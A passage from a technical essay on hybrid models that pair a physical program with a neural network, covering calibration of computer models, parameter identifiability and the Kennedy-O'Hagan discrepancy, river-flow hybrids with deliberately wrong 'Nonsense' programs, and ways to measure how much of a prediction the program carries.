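More data make the estimate more precise but do not correct it. With 91 observations between 0.1 and 4, the estimate differs from the true value by more than six times the stated uncertainty. The one nearly correct entry, 0.656, is close only because of noise, since unlimited data over the same range give 0.605. The estimate also falls when the data come from higher x, because the losses there are larger and a straight line can fit them only with a lower slope.

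Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan then added a zero-mean Gaussian process as the discrepancy. The posterior for β became much wider and no longer concentrated around a wrong value as the data grew, but it still missed 0.65. Predictions improved. They were accurate at x = 1.5, inside the range of the data, and got better with more observations, but more data did not help at x = 6, outside that range.

What did recover the true value was specific knowledge about the losses. A machine that receives no effort does no work, its losses are negligible at very small efforts, and they grow from there. O'Hagan expressed this as four conditions on the discrepancy, where a prime marks a slope:

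δ(0) = 0,  δ′(0) = 0,  δ′(0.5) < 0,  δ′(1.5) < 0

These conditions are so effective because the slope of the true curve at any x is β + δ′(x). Setting δ′(0) = 0 therefore makes β equal to the slope at zero, which is 0.65. The third condition alone rules out all three values in the table's last row, because it requires β to exceed the slope at x = 0.5, which is 0.619.

Even with the correct β, the program can predict poorly outside the range of the data. At x = 6 the machine's output is 3.0. The line with the true slope predicts 3.9, while the line with the biased slope of 0.565 predicts 3.4, which is closer. O'Hagan treats extrapolation as the hardest task because it requires good knowledge of δ where there are no measurements.

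His second example concerns an object that heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium does. The program is θ₁t·exp(−θ₂t), where t is time, and the true curve is 10t/(1 + t²/10)^1.5. θ₁ corresponds to the initial heating rate, which is 10. θ₂ has no clear counterpart in reality because the real cooling is not exponential. O'Hagan had to choose a definition for it, based on the curve's slope at its point of inflection, which gave a value of 0.413. When he fitted the program without a discrepancy to data from t = 0.4 to t = 4, he estimated θ₂ as 0.401, well within the estimate's uncertainty of 0.413. He estimated the heating rate as 12.77, almost 28 percent too high.

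### The prior settles what the data cannot

Adding the discrepancy δ failed to recover β because δ can offset any change in β, as the network does when the profile loss is flat. *Variational Calibration of Computer Models* (2018) reports that statisticians raised this problem in the published discussion of Kennedy and O'Hagan's paper.

The posterior for θ is not flat, however. A Gaussian process gives some functions a higher probability than others, so the posterior concentrates on values of θ whose discrepancies are probable under the prior. Tuo and Wu worked out the consequence for a simplified version with noiseless observations, a fast simulator and fixed correlations. The most likely θ is then the one that minimises

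r(θ)ᵀ Φ⁻¹ r(θ)

where r(θ) lists the differences between the observations and the program's output, and Φ is the matrix of correlations that the modeller assumed between them. Ordinary least squares would minimise r(θ)ᵀr(θ). The matrix Φ⁻¹ changes which errors count as large, and its effect remains however many observations there are.

*Bayesian Calibration of Inexact Computer Models* (Plumlee, 2017) gives an example with two inputs. The program is θ/4 + 2x + sin(θx), and the true outputs are 2.3 at x = 1 and 3.9 at x = 2. No θ matches both. Minimising the sum of squared errors gives θ = 0.022, and the program is then 0.27 too low at the first input and 0.15 too high at the second. If the two errors are instead assumed to have a correlation of 0.75, errors in opposite directions become improbable. The estimate then moves to −0.108, where the program is too low at both inputs and the sum of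 squared errors is more than twice as large.

This matters less for prediction. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (Tuo and Wu, 2017) describes the method as unstable for estimating parameters but more robust for predicting the system's response, because the discrepancy term compensates for a poor estimate of θ. In a hybrid with a neural residual, the network's design and training influence θ much as the prior does, but their influence is harder to write down.

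### Choosing the closest program

Tuo and Wu responded by changing the definition of θ. Since the data cannot single out a true value, they define the target as the θ that brings the program closest to reality, measured by the squared error over a chosen range of inputs:

D(θ) = ∫ (y(x) − f(x; θ))² dx

The θ that minimises D is called the L² projection, written θ*. They choose θ* because it gives the program the smallest expected squared error if a future input is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range. They assume that only one value of θ minimises D.

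Plumlee showed that this definition restricts what the discrepancy can look like. At a minimum in the interior of the permitted range of θ, the derivative of D is zero:

dD/dθ = −2 ∫ (∂f/∂θ)(y − f) dx = 0

At θ*, the difference y − f is the discrepancy δ, so

∫ (∂f/∂θ) δ(x) dx = 0

The derivative ∂f/∂θ is the program's sensitivity to θ, or how much its output at x changes when θ changes slightly. Two functions are orthogonal when their product integrates to zero, so the condition requires the discrepancy to be orthogonal to the program's sensitivity. Otherwise, a small change in θ would reduce the error, and θ* would not be the closest value. A program with several parameters has one such condition for each parameter. The condition can fail when θ* lies at the edge of the permitted range. If the program is nonlinear in θ, values that are not the closest may also satisfy the condition.

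For the spring, f = θx, so the sensitivity is simply x. The condition becomes

∫ x(2x + 0.5x³ − θx) dx = 0

and solving for θ gives

θ* = 2 + 0.5 · (average of x⁴) / (average of x²)

If x is uniform between −L and L, the average of x² is L²/3 and the average of x⁴ is L⁴/5, so θ* = 2 + 0.3L². θ* is therefore 2.3 for stretches between −1 and 1, and 3.2 for stretches between −2 and 2.

The best parameter value depends on how we measure closeness. Plumlee also considers a distance that adds the squared error in the curve's slope to the squared error in its height. For the spring between −1 and 1, minimizing this distance gives 2.45.

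| Definition of θ | θ | What remains for the network |
|---|---|---|
| Stiffness at very small stretches | 2 | 0.5x³ |
| Closest in height, −1 to 1 | 2.3 | 0.5x³ − 0.3x |
| Closest in height and slope, −1 to 1 | 2.45 | 0.5x³ − 0.45x |
| Closest in height, −2 to 2 | 3.2 | 0.5x³ − 1.2x |

The closest value is unique once the range, the weight given to each part of it and the measure of distance are fixed. Two laboratories that make the same choices will agree, apart from noise. If one stretches its springs twice as far as the other, it will report 3.2 and the other will report 2.3, even though the springs are identical and neither laboratory has made a mistake. The closest value approaches 2 only as the range shrinks towards zero.

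The closest θ also makes the network's output smallest. For stretches between −1 and 1, the mean square of that output is 0.036 when θ is 2 and 0.006 when θ is 2.3. A training rule that keeps the network's output small will therefore tend to increase the program's share of the prediction but move θ away from its physical value, the spring's stiffness at small stretches.

The two definitions sometimes agree. If the force were 2x + 0.5x², the missing term would be orthogonal to x over any range symmetric around zero, so the closest value would be 2 for every such range. The damped pendulum is close to this case when we compare rates of change instead of whole trajectories. Its missing term is proportional to the velocity v, and the program's sensitivity to ω₀² is −sin q. Over a complete swing, the pendulum passes through each angle in both directions, so the positive and negative values of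 v·sin q nearly cancel and their average is almost zero. This may partly explain why Yin and colleagues' estimate of ω₀ improved when they added a network and kept its contribution small.

### Estimating the closest value

The full curve y(x) is unknown in practice, so *Efficient Calibration for Imperfect Computer Models* (Tuo and Wu, 2015) estimates θ* from noisy measurements in two steps. It first fits a smooth curve to the measurements without using the program, then finds the θ whose program output is closest to that curve. As the number of measurements n grows, the error in the estimate of θ* shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, under conditions that include a smooth true curve and measurements taken at points chosen uniformly at random over the range.

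Fitting the program directly by ordinary least squares approaches the same value, but less efficiently, because the discrepancy makes the estimate depend on which inputs happen to be in the sample. Even without noise, a few extra measurements at large stretches would raise the spring's θ. The two-step method averages over the whole range once it has the smooth curve, so for large n only the measurement noise matters.

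Plumlee keeps the Bayesian approach but changes the Gaussian process prior. He removes the part that could vary along with the program's sensitivity, so every discrepancy the prior can produce satisfies the orthogonality condition. Later researchers built the same condition into neural residuals.

He tested the new prior on a falling ball. The program assumes constant acceleration g, while the simulated ball also meets air resistance. The true g is 10 and the true initial velocity is −1, yet over the first second a program with g = 6 and an initial velocity of −1.5 matches the ball's height better than one with the true values. This is because air resistance reduces the ball's acceleration from 9.8 to about 1.6 during that second, with an average of about 5.5. With eight observations, the program's fitted curves remained widely spread under Kennedy and O'Hagan's prior, even with little measurement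 noise, but closed in on the true path under the orthogonal prior. On recordings of electric current through sodium channels in heart cells, where nobody knows the true parameters, the orthogonal prior also gave program curves that lay closer to the data and varied less.

These results show that the program can track the system more closely and with less uncertainty, but they do not show that g is 6. Using that value to predict a fall in a vacuum would give a badly wrong answer, because the 6 already includes the effect of the air.

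θ* can also be defined over a different range from the one the data cover. In another of Plumlee's examples, the range of interest runs from 0 to 1 but the observations stop at 0.8. A fit that ignores the discrepancy overestimates θ*, because the program's largest errors lie above 0.8. The orthogonal prior centred the estimate correctly, but between 0.8 and 1 that estimate relies on the prior rather than on measurements.

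### A physical constant or a best approximation?

Plumlee applies the second definition to every parameter, whether or not it has a physical name. He treats θ as determined by the real system, the program and the chosen measure of distance. O'Hagan instead separates physical parameters, which have true values that scientists want to know, from tuning parameters, which people adjust only to make the model fit. In his view, the simple machine has a true β, and an estimate of 0.565 is biased.

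Each view of the parameters also involves a choice about what the discrepancy means. *Learning model discrepancy* (Gardner, Rogers and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the mismatch that remains when the parameters have their true values, which assumes that such values exist. According to the documentation of the software package mogp-emulator, the discrepancy itself has no true value and is best seen as a tool for representing a very complex difference simply.

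The right definition depends on how θ will be used. If the hybrid only has to predict within the range of its data, neither is necessary. The closest value suits an engineer who needs a simple program to stand in for the system over a stated range. It also suits someone comparing two programs, because each is then judged at its best fit. But a scientist who wants to use θ in another experiment, or to predict what happens after removing the air or replacing a part, needs the physical value. For that, θ must refer to something outside the model. A separate measurement can establish that it does, as when De Groote and colleagues measured the spring in their crank mechanism on its own. O'Hagan's θ₂ is a harder case, because its physical meaning depends on a convention that another researcher might not share.

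The same ambiguity arises in spatial statistics. Suppose an epidemiologist estimates how disease rates depend on income across districts, then adds an error term that varies smoothly over the map because neighbouring districts tend to be similar. If income also varies smoothly, the error term can absorb part of its effect, and the coefficient for income may change a great deal. *Adding Spatially-Correlated Errors Can Mess Up the Fixed Effect You Love* (Hodges and Reich, 2010) warns of this problem. But the researcher may want the coefficient to change. The blog post *Can't remember anything at all* points out that people often add such structure to separate its effects from those of the variable they care about.

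Paciorek (2010), in *The Importance of Scale for Spatial-Confounding Bias*, found that the added term can reduce bias from an unmeasured cause only if the variable of interest also varies over shorter distances than that cause does. By analogy, a residual network limited to smooth functions could easily reproduce a part of the program as smooth as θx, but could not easily reproduce a part that changes rapidly with x.

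More recent work has developed both definitions without settling on one. *General Bayesian L2 calibration of mathematical models* (2021) continues the closest-fit approach. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) returns to the physical definition. It argues that a discrepancy exists even when the true parameters are known, and proposes estimating them with a more structured model of the discrepancy. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) still calls Kennedy and O'Hagan's method a widely accepted standard for prediction within the data, but one with serious drawbacks when the parameters are the main goal. The remedies it lists include constraining the discrepancy, defining θ differently and measuring several outputs at once. Measuring several outputs helps for the same reason as the second equation in the two-species example.

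An easy check on a physical parameter is to refit the program on different ranges of the data. A constant of nature should not depend on the range, but the simple machine's slope fell from 0.605 on inputs between 0.1 and 2 to 0.529 on inputs between 2 and 6. If θ shifts by more than noise can explain, its fitted value is at least partly an approximation. Stability is weaker evidence, because the same bias can recur on every range. If the spring's force were 2x + 0.5 sin(100x) + 0.3x, fitting the program θx would give a θ of about 2.3 on every wide range, and refitting would not show whether the extra 0.3 belonged to the spring or to something attached to it.

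## Does the network override the program on real data?

Refitting a program on different ranges of the data tests its parameters. A cruder test replaces the whole program with one that experts know to be wrong, retrains the hybrid and measures how much accuracy it loses. If it loses little, the original hybrid's accuracy was not evidence for its program. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024), in *To bucket or not to bucket*, ran this test on rivers across Great Britain. Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *When physics gets in the way*, repeated it and examined the inside of the hybrids more closely.

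Both studies predict a river's daily flow from the weather. The usual program for this task treats the river's basin, the land that drains into it, as a few connected buckets of water. Rain and melting snow fill the buckets, evaporation and drainage empty them, and the program accounts for all the water that enters. Its parameters include the buckets' sizes and how fast they drain.

The network is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence day by day and carries a memory forward. It receives rainfall, temperature, potential evaporation (the amount that would evaporate if water were plentiful), and fixed facts about each basin, such as its area and soil. Used alone, the LSTM predicts the flow directly. In the hybrids, it outputs a new set of program parameters for every day, within ranges the researchers chose, and the program uses them to calculate the flow.

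A 2022 study by Feng and colleagues prompted the work. They showed that hybrids of this kind could rival a pure network on American rivers, but warned that such a model might behave more like a variant of the LSTM than like a meaningful description of a basin.

### Three programs, one of them nonsense

The standard program was the Simple Hydrological Model (SHM), a slightly altered version of a model hydrologists have used for decades. It has eight parameters and five stores. Water from rain and snowmelt first passes through a snow store. When a lot arrives at once, the excess goes to a fast-flow store, and the rest enters the soil store. Some of the soil water evaporates, and some drains into two more stores: interflow, which moves sideways through the ground, and baseflow, the slow supply that keeps a river running in dry weather.

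The second program, Bucket, has one store and two parameters, one that sets how fast the store drains and one that scales the evaporation. The third, which the researchers named Nonsense, has no fast-flow store and connects the others in an implausible order. Rain goes straight into the baseflow store, then to interflow, and finally to the soil, which drains into the river.

The data covered 671 basins. The researchers trained the models on the years from 1980 to 1997 and tested them on 1998 to 2008. They scored each basin by its Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE):

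NSE = 1 − Σ(observed − predicted)² / Σ(observed − average observed)²

A perfect forecast scores 1. A forecast that always gives the river's average flow scores 0, and anything worse is negative. A score of 0.8 means that the squared error is a fifth of what the constant forecast would produce. These are the median scores over all basins from the 2026 study:

| Program | Program alone | Program with network |
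|---|---|---|
| SHM | 0.747 | 0.839 |
| Bucket | 0.582 | 0.852 |
| Nonsense | 0.511 | 0.801 |
| None (LSTM only) | – | 0.865 |

Without the network, the best and worst programs differ by 0.236. With it, the gap shrinks to 0.051 and the single bucket overtakes the standard model. The Nonsense hybrid also has a higher median than SHM alone. In the 2024 study, the hybrid beat SHM in 60 percent of the basins, even though the researchers had calibrated SHM separately for each basin and kept the better of two calibration methods.

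A hybrid's score of 0.80 alone therefore does not show whether its program is sensible. Anyone who used hybrid scores to choose between theories of how a basin works would choose the single bucket. For this reason, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues advise against comparing programs by their hybrids' performance.

The Bucket hybrid's small lead over the SHM hybrid appeared in both studies, with medians of 0.86 and 0.84 in 2024. A program that omits reservoirs and water withdrawals might be at an unfair disadvantage in basins that have them, so the researchers also examined 60 basins with little human interference and enough area for daily data to capture their changes in flow. In those basins, the hybrids scored 0.88 with Bucket, 0.87 with SHM and 0.82 with Nonsense, while SHM alone stayed at 0.76. The two studies share three authors and the same data set, so the second shows that the result survives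 changes in the training procedure but does not show that it holds for other rivers.

None of the hybrids had a higher median than the LSTM. Whether that counts against them depends on why the network was added. In a published exchange with Álvarez Chaves, a referee of the 2026 paper objected that it tests whether the program helps the network, while modellers usually add the network to help the program. By that standard the SHM hybrid succeeds, since its median is 0.092 higher than that of SHM alone, but so does the Nonsense hybrid, with a gain of 0.290. An improvement over the program alone therefore shows that the network has supplied something useful, but gives no reason to believe the program.

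### What the program still restricts

The Nonsense hybrid had the lowest median of the three hybrids in both studies, so the network could not fully compensate for the program. In this hybrid, water passes through three stores in sequence, and each one delays it. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues found that training moved the drainage parameters of the first two stores to the limits of their permitted ranges, where the delay is shortest. They suspect that wider ranges would have raised the score further. Some of the program's constraint on the network therefore came from the parameter limits the modellers set rather than from the program's equations.

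The median also doesn't show how badly the models do in their worst basins. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues report a second measure, the area under the cumulative curve of the scores, which gives more weight to basins with poor scores; lower values are better. On this measure, the Nonsense hybrid (0.265) is hardly better than SHM alone (0.267), although its median is much higher. The LSTM scores 0.123, the Bucket hybrid 0.147 and the SHM hybrid 0.216.

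Conservation of water explains some of the failures. In the 2024 study, the SHM hybrid scored below zero in 44 of 669 basins, compared with 3 for the LSTM. Of those 44 basins, 37 were also among the worst for SHM alone, which suggests faulty input data. If the records understate the rainfall, an LSTM can learn to predict more flow than the recorded rain could supply. A hybrid cannot, because its program never creates water. Here the program did constrain the network, and the constraint made the forecasts worse. Real basins also conserve water, so the error is more likely to be in the recorded rainfall than in the program's conservation law. A program can therefore be right about conservation and still lower the score, and a hybrid can score well even if its program is false.

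### How a changing parameter cancels a store

The single bucket shows why daily parameters give the network so much freedom. If the bucket holds S millimetres of water and drains at the rate

Q = S/k

then a fixed k ties the flow to the amount stored. With k = 25, a bucket holding 50 mm releases 2 mm a day, and it has to hold 250 mm before it can release 10. If k can change every day, the same 50 mm can supply 10 mm (k = 5) or 0.5 mm (k = 100). To produce any desired flow q, the network only has to output k = S/q. The 2024 study allowed k to range from 1 to 500, so the bucket could release anything from all of its water to a five-hundredth of it.

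The drainage equation by itself then rules out very little. The water balance still applies, but the network partly controls that too, because it can scale evaporation by any factor from 0 to 1.5. To choose the right k, the network also has to estimate the flow from the weather, as it would without a program. This is consistent with the Bucket hybrid scoring only 0.013 below the LSTM.

Álvarez Chaves and colleagues watched this happen in a simulation where they knew the right answer. They took real rainfall and evaporation from five basins and generated the flow with a one-store program of their own:

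Q = S^β / k, with β = 1.2 and k = 24

A third parameter, set to 0.8, scaled the evaporation. They then trained hybrids with different programs on this noise-free flow. One had a linear store, Q = S/k, which also overflowed above a certain level. Below that level, a linear store matches the true one exactly if

k = 24 / S^0.2

so k should fall as the store fills. At 10 mm it should be about 15, and at 100 mm about 9.5. The trained network did vary k in this direction, with high values when the flow was low and low values when it was high. A hybrid with two linear stores behaved similarly. Both fitted the data practically perfectly with the wrong program.

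The network does not always override the program. When the hybrid contained the true program, the network produced almost constant parameters that matched the true values of 0.8, 1.2 and 24. The fit alone did not force this result, since β = 1.1 with k = 24/S^0.1 would have given the same flows. Something in the training favoured the constant solution, which is easiest to find with noise-free data from a known program.

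Another hybrid had the true program plus an unnecessary parameter, a minimum storage below which nothing flows out. The network held this parameter at zero, which restored the true program. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues find this hopeful, because what the network switches off may show modellers where their program is too complicated.

### The stores of a real basin

With real rivers, no one can compare the parameters with true values, but one can still follow the water through the stores. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues did this for basin 73014, where all the hybrids predicted about equally well. In the Nonsense program, the soil store passes on part of the water that reaches it:

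outflow = inflow × (s / s_max)^β

Here s is the water in the soil and s_max is the soil's capacity. If the soil is half full and β is 2, a quarter of the incoming water passes through. A soil with a fixed capacity holds water back when it is dry and releases more as it fills up. In the hybrid, however, the network changed the capacity from day to day, keeping it close to the amount of water present. The ratio s/s_max therefore stays near 1, and the store, though still in the program, lets nearly all the incoming water straight through.

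The network disabled the baseflow store in a different way. It adjusted the drainage so that the water level barely changed, and it raised the drainage rate sharply to match a flood peak in January 2005. Together, these changes turned three stores in a row into something close to a single store with a delay, which resembles the Bucket program more than the Nonsense program. The average soil capacity was 83.5 mm in the hybrid and 398.6 mm when the researchers fitted the program alone, and a hydrologist could learn little about the basin's soil from either value.

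The network also rearranged the standard program, SHM. In the same basin, the SHM hybrid made no use of the baseflow store and sent most of the water through the fast-flow store. This change wasn't visible in the plotted flows, because SHM alone had already predicted this river well and the network improved the forecast only slightly. This case is more worrying than the Nonsense hybrid because a hydrologist might well read the SHM hybrid as a normal account of groundwater and soil, while nobody would trust the Nonsense program to begin with.

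Every forecast in these hybrids passes through the program's unchanged equations, so a complete record of the daily parameters and the water in each store would describe the computation faithfully. But the usual reading of the program, in which baseflow is a slow reserve and soil capacity is a property of the ground, is no longer accurate because the network has changed what the stores do.

The researchers chose basin 73014 as an illustration, so it does not show how often this happens. For the full data set, they used an entropy-based measure of the network's activity instead of tracing the water through every basin.

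A changing parameter also does not always mean that the network is overriding the program. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues plotted the daily parameters of the SHM hybrid for two basins. In basin 15016, most of them followed the seasons. The soil's capacity and β rose in dry periods, which holds back more water, and baseflow drained more slowly, which is consistent with dry soil conducting water less well. In basin 9002, most of the parameters fluctuated rapidly. The network had raised the NSE there from 0.73 to 0.90, a gain four times as large as in basin 15016. The researchers conclude that the rapid changes compensate for processes missing from the program. Seasonal changes are easier to justify physically, although the researchers note that some of a program's deficiencies also call for seasonal corrections.

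### Does recovering soil moisture vindicate the program?

Supporters of hybrids reasonably reply that a program's stores have names and units, so a hybrid trained only on river flow also estimates quantities that were not in its training data, such as the water in the soil. If those estimates are right, the program must be at least partly right.

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues tested this by comparing the soil store of the SHM hybrid with ERA5-Land, a reconstruction of past land conditions that combines weather observations with a physical model. The median correlation over 669 basins was 0.86. The hybrid's soil store also had a median correlation of 0.96 with that of SHM alone, so in most basins the network had changed the pattern of rises and falls only a little. Taken alone, these correlations are some evidence that the network does not override the program.

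The researchers then ran the same check on the other two hybrids.

| Source of the soil-moisture estimate | Median correlation with ERA5-Land |
|---|---|
| SHM alone | 0.86 |
| SHM hybrid | 0.86 |
| Nonsense hybrid | 0.85 |
| Bucket hybrid | 0.82 |
| LSTM with a probe | 0.90 |

The Nonsense hybrid did almost as well as the SHM hybrid, even though in its program rain reaches the soil last. The Bucket program has no separate soil store. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues attribute the high correlations to the inputs. Soil moisture depends strongly on rainfall and evaporation, and every model receives both, so almost any store that rain fills and evaporation empties will rise and fall at roughly the right times.

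A check like this supports a program only if a wrong program would fail it, and here the wrong program passed. Correlation is also a lenient measure because it doesn't depend on the overall amount of water. A store that always held a fifth of the correct amount would still have a perfect correlation. ERA5-Land is partly the output of a model, so agreement with it is weaker evidence than agreement with measurements taken in the ground.

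The result in the last row of the table reduces the hybrid's practical advantage. A probe is a small model that estimates another quantity from the internal memory of a trained LSTM. In 2022, Lees and colleagues used one to extract soil moisture from an LSTM with no program in it, and their estimates correlated better with ERA5-Land than the hybrid's did. The probe must be trained on some soil-moisture data and the hybrid needs none, so the hybrid still has an advantage where no such data exist. But the probe can be as simple as a linear formula, which needs few data points.

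Álvarez Chaves and colleagues add an objection that would apply even if the correlations had distinguished between the programs. Comparing a store with an outside variable assumes that the store still has the role its name suggests, but the network may have changed that role. They therefore argue that such correlations should not be the only standard for judging a hybrid.

De Groote and colleagues were able to apply a stricter check to their slider-crank because they had measured its spring separately. Hydrologists have no equally convenient measurement for a basin, but they could at least compare the hybrids on quantities that the weather determines less completely.

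### How far the result carries

In the river hybrids, the network controls the program's parameters and adds nothing to its output. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues call this arguably the most constrained kind of hybrid, because the network can affect the forecast only through the program. A residual network added to the output would not have to satisfy the water balance, so it could add water that never fell. There is no reason to expect such an unrestricted residual to leave the program more intact, though these experiments did not test one.

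The network's share is harder to see here than in an additive hybrid. The program calculates the entire forecast, so the network's share is not a separate number, and one has to look for it in how the parameters change. The parameters are also open to a different doubt. In an additive hybrid, θ is a single value that may be wrong, but here it is a series of daily values, and only some of its variation may correspond to anything in the basin.

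Álvarez Chaves and colleagues also tried two other arrangements. In one, the network could change only β, in the soil store of SHM, while the other seven parameters stayed fixed. This predicted slightly better than SHM alone but worse than the hybrid in which the network could change all eight. Much of the hybrid's gain in accuracy therefore depended on letting the network alter several parts of the program at once, which also let it bypass stores.

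In the other arrangement, the program ran first with fixed parameters and passed its forecast and the contents of its stores to an LSTM, which made the final prediction. With each of the three programs, this hybrid performed close to the plain LSTM but no better. Similar scores are expected because the LSTM's prediction does not have to depend on the outputs of a poor program.

Three features of the experiments limit the conclusion. The first is the amount of data. The experiments used seventeen years of daily records from 671 basins, or roughly four million basin-days, which is enough for an LSTM to learn the task without help. Engineers often turn to hybrids because they have far less data, and Álvarez Chaves and colleagues say that how well hybrids perform on small data sets is an open question. With fewer examples, a network might fail to learn the patterns that cancel a store, and a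 sensible program might then clearly outperform a nonsensical one.

The tests also covered only later years on the same rivers, under broadly similar conditions. A forecast for a river without any records, or for a much drier climate, would depend more on whether the stores behave like real ones. The SHM and Nonsense hybrids could therefore differ more there than their scores on these rivers suggest.

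The researchers trained the hybrids on river flow alone. The referee argued that this makes it easier for errors in one part of the program to offset errors in another, so that many internal arrangements give the same flow. Hydrologists call this equifinality, a problem closely related to the lack of identifiability in the self-activation loop. Measuring the second species helped in the two-species loop, and training on soil moisture or evaporation as well as flow might similarly stop the network from making a store physically meaningless. The 2026 paper mentions training on several variables as a use for its method but does not try it.

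## How can one measure how much of a prediction the program carries?

The river hybrids' accuracy did not show how much their programs contributed, and tracing water through every store is slow for hundreds of basins. Some more direct measures compare the program with the hybrid's own prediction to test whether the program is a faithful explanation. Others compare the hybrid or its parameters with the real system, which gives evidence about whether the program is true.

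### Switching the network off

The simplest measure is how well the program predicts alone, with the network deleted and θ kept at its value in the trained hybrid. In the running example, x is evenly spread between −1 and 1, and the score is the one used for the river forecasts, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The hybrid scores 1 at every θ, but the program alone scores 0.98 at θ = 2, 0 at θ = 0 and −10.2 at θ = 10.

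θ has to come from the hybrid. Refitting the program first would show how well it can do by itself, which is a different matter. In basin 73014, the standard program predicted the river well alone, yet its baseflow store did nothing once the network was attached. It also matters what one compares the program's output with. Its distance from the hybrid's prediction measures fidelity, while its distance from the observations measures accuracy. The two nearly coincide when the hybrid fits well, but a poor hybrid can have a program that resembles it closely and is just as wrong.

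Research on concept-based models uses a version of this test. These models first predict features that people can name, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and derive their answers from them. Some also have a sidechannel, a second route for information that the named features leave out. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) defines a Sidechannel Independence Score as the share of cases in which removing the sidechannel leaves the answer unchanged. With n independent test cases, the probability that the measured share is off by ε or more is at most 2exp(−2nε²). For 1,000 cases and an error of 0.05, this bound is 1.3 percent. A hybrid that predicts quantities would need a tolerance, because two computed numbers are rarely identical.

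Deleting the network, which sets its output to zero, can make a useful program look useless. Suppose the truth is y = 2x + 5, the program is θx with θ = 2, and the network has learned the constant 5. The program alone then scores −17.75, although it accounts for all the variation in the predictions. Replacing the network's output with its average instead of zero avoids this problem. The remaining part may also score badly because it has never been trained to work without the deleted part. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) addresses this by randomly dropping the whole sidechannel during training, so that the model can also predict from the named concepts alone.

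In other kinds of hybrid, deleting the network may not be a sensible test. If a network stands in for predation, setting it to zero removes predation from the model, and a bad forecast then shows only that the equation needed the term. If the network sets the program's parameters, one can hold each parameter at its average over time to see how much accuracy depended on the changes. If the network transforms the program's output, as in h(x) = g(x, f(x)), one can swap the program's outputs between cases while keeping x fixed and check whether the predictions change. The program is unused if they stay the same. A change shows that the network responds to the program's output, though perhaps not as a reader of the equations would expect.

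### Comparing the sizes of the two parts

*Hybrid System Identification of Electric Freight Transition Dynamics* (2026) combines a polynomial program with a neural correction and reports a Hybrid Contribution Ratio, the magnitude of the correction divided by that of the program's term. When the ratio is far below 1, the paper treats the correction as a minor adjustment to a dominant program. When it is 1 or above, the network dominates, and the paper takes this as a sign that the polynomial has failed to capture the system's structure.

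The trouble with such a ratio is that the sizes of two parts do not add up to the size of their sum. For an additive hybrid,

mean of h² = mean of f² + mean of g² + 2 · mean of fg

The last term is the cross term. It is positive when the program and the network tend to push the prediction in the same direction, and negative when they work against each other. The running example between −1 and 1 gives these values, each divided by the mean square of the output:

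| θ | Program | Network | Cross term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| 2.3 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0 |
| 10 | 18.8 | 11.2 | −29.0 |

At θ = 10 the program's mean square is about 19 times that of the output, and most of the network's output cancels the program's. Yet the ratio of the network's root mean square to the program's is only 0.77, so by the rule above the program would count as the larger component. The ratio stays below 1 for every slope above 1.15. The large negative cross term reveals the cancellation.

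At θ = 1 the difficulty is milder but harder to resolve. Nearly half of the output's mean square lies in the cross term, and no rule for dividing it between program and network is obviously right. The cross term vanishes only at θ = 0, where the program contributes nothing, and at θ = 2.3, the closest-fitting slope, where the remainder is orthogonal to the program's sensitivity. At θ = 2.3 the network accounts for 0.3 percent of the output's mean square, without qualification. At θ = 2, the spring's actual stiffness for small stretches, the network's own mean square is 2 percent of the output's.

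When the network sits inside a differential equation, the size of a rate of change may also not reflect its effect on the forecast. If the program contributes sin t to the rate of change of x and the network contributes a constant 0.01, the network's root mean square is about 1.4 percent of the program's. But the program's contribution to x oscillates between 0 and 2, while the network's grows steadily and reaches 10 after 1,000 units of time. For long forecasts, one should therefore compare accumulated contributions too, although the program's share depends on a path that the network also affects.

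### Small on average, decisive in rare cases

In an invented example, a hybrid model predicts a river's level, and its program always predicts 2 metres. Over 1,000 days, the network adds 0.1 metres on 990 days and 3 metres on the other 10. The mean square of the network's contribution is about 2 percent of the output's. But if the authorities issue a flood warning when the predicted level is above 4 metres, the program alone would never trigger one. Counting the days on which the program alone gives the same decision as the hybrid does not help, because the two agree on 99 percent of days.

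The remedy is to calculate the measures separately for the cases that matter, here the floods. Similarly, the sidechannel in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* mainly supports classes that the model cannot predict from the named concepts. A residual network will often show the same pattern, since training reduces the error most where the program leaves the most to correct.

An average share also applies only to the range over which it was calculated. With θ = 2, the network supplies 20 percent of the force at x = 1 (0.5 of 2.5 units) and 50 percent at x = 2 (4 of 8 units). A user who stretches the spring twice as far therefore cannot rely on the 2 percent average.

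When the program's output and the neural residual nearly cancel, the program's percentage share of a single prediction becomes meaningless, so it is better to report both amounts in their original units. Estimates for rare events can also be imprecise because there are few cases to measure. With ten floods, the bound given earlier allows up to a one-in-three chance that the measured share of unchanged decisions is off by 0.3 or more.

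### Refitting from different starting points

A single trained hybrid cannot show whether training could just as well have split the prediction differently between the program and the network, but retraining from several random seeds, which set the starting values, may reveal it. If one run of the running example ends at θ = 1.5 and another at θ = 2.5, their networks will have learned 0.5x + 0.5x³ and −0.5x + 0.5x³. From the first run to the second, the program's output changes by x and the network's by −x. Plotting one change against the other gives a line with a slope of −1, which is good evidence of confounding. If θ agrees between runs and g differs only where there are few data, the network's function is in doubt in that region, and the program's parameter is less suspect.

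For this to work, the seeds have to change the starting value of θ as well as the network's weights. Otherwise every run may stop near the same θ simply because it started there. Staged training can produce agreement even more directly. *Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models for Robust Estimation of Time-Dependent Intervention Outcomes* (2026) first determines the program's parameters, with help from simulated data, then freezes the program and trains the correction, so restarting only the correction would return identical parameters every time. The paper warns against reading these parameters as estimates of the true values and calls them "effective parameters" that make the program useful to the rest of the model.

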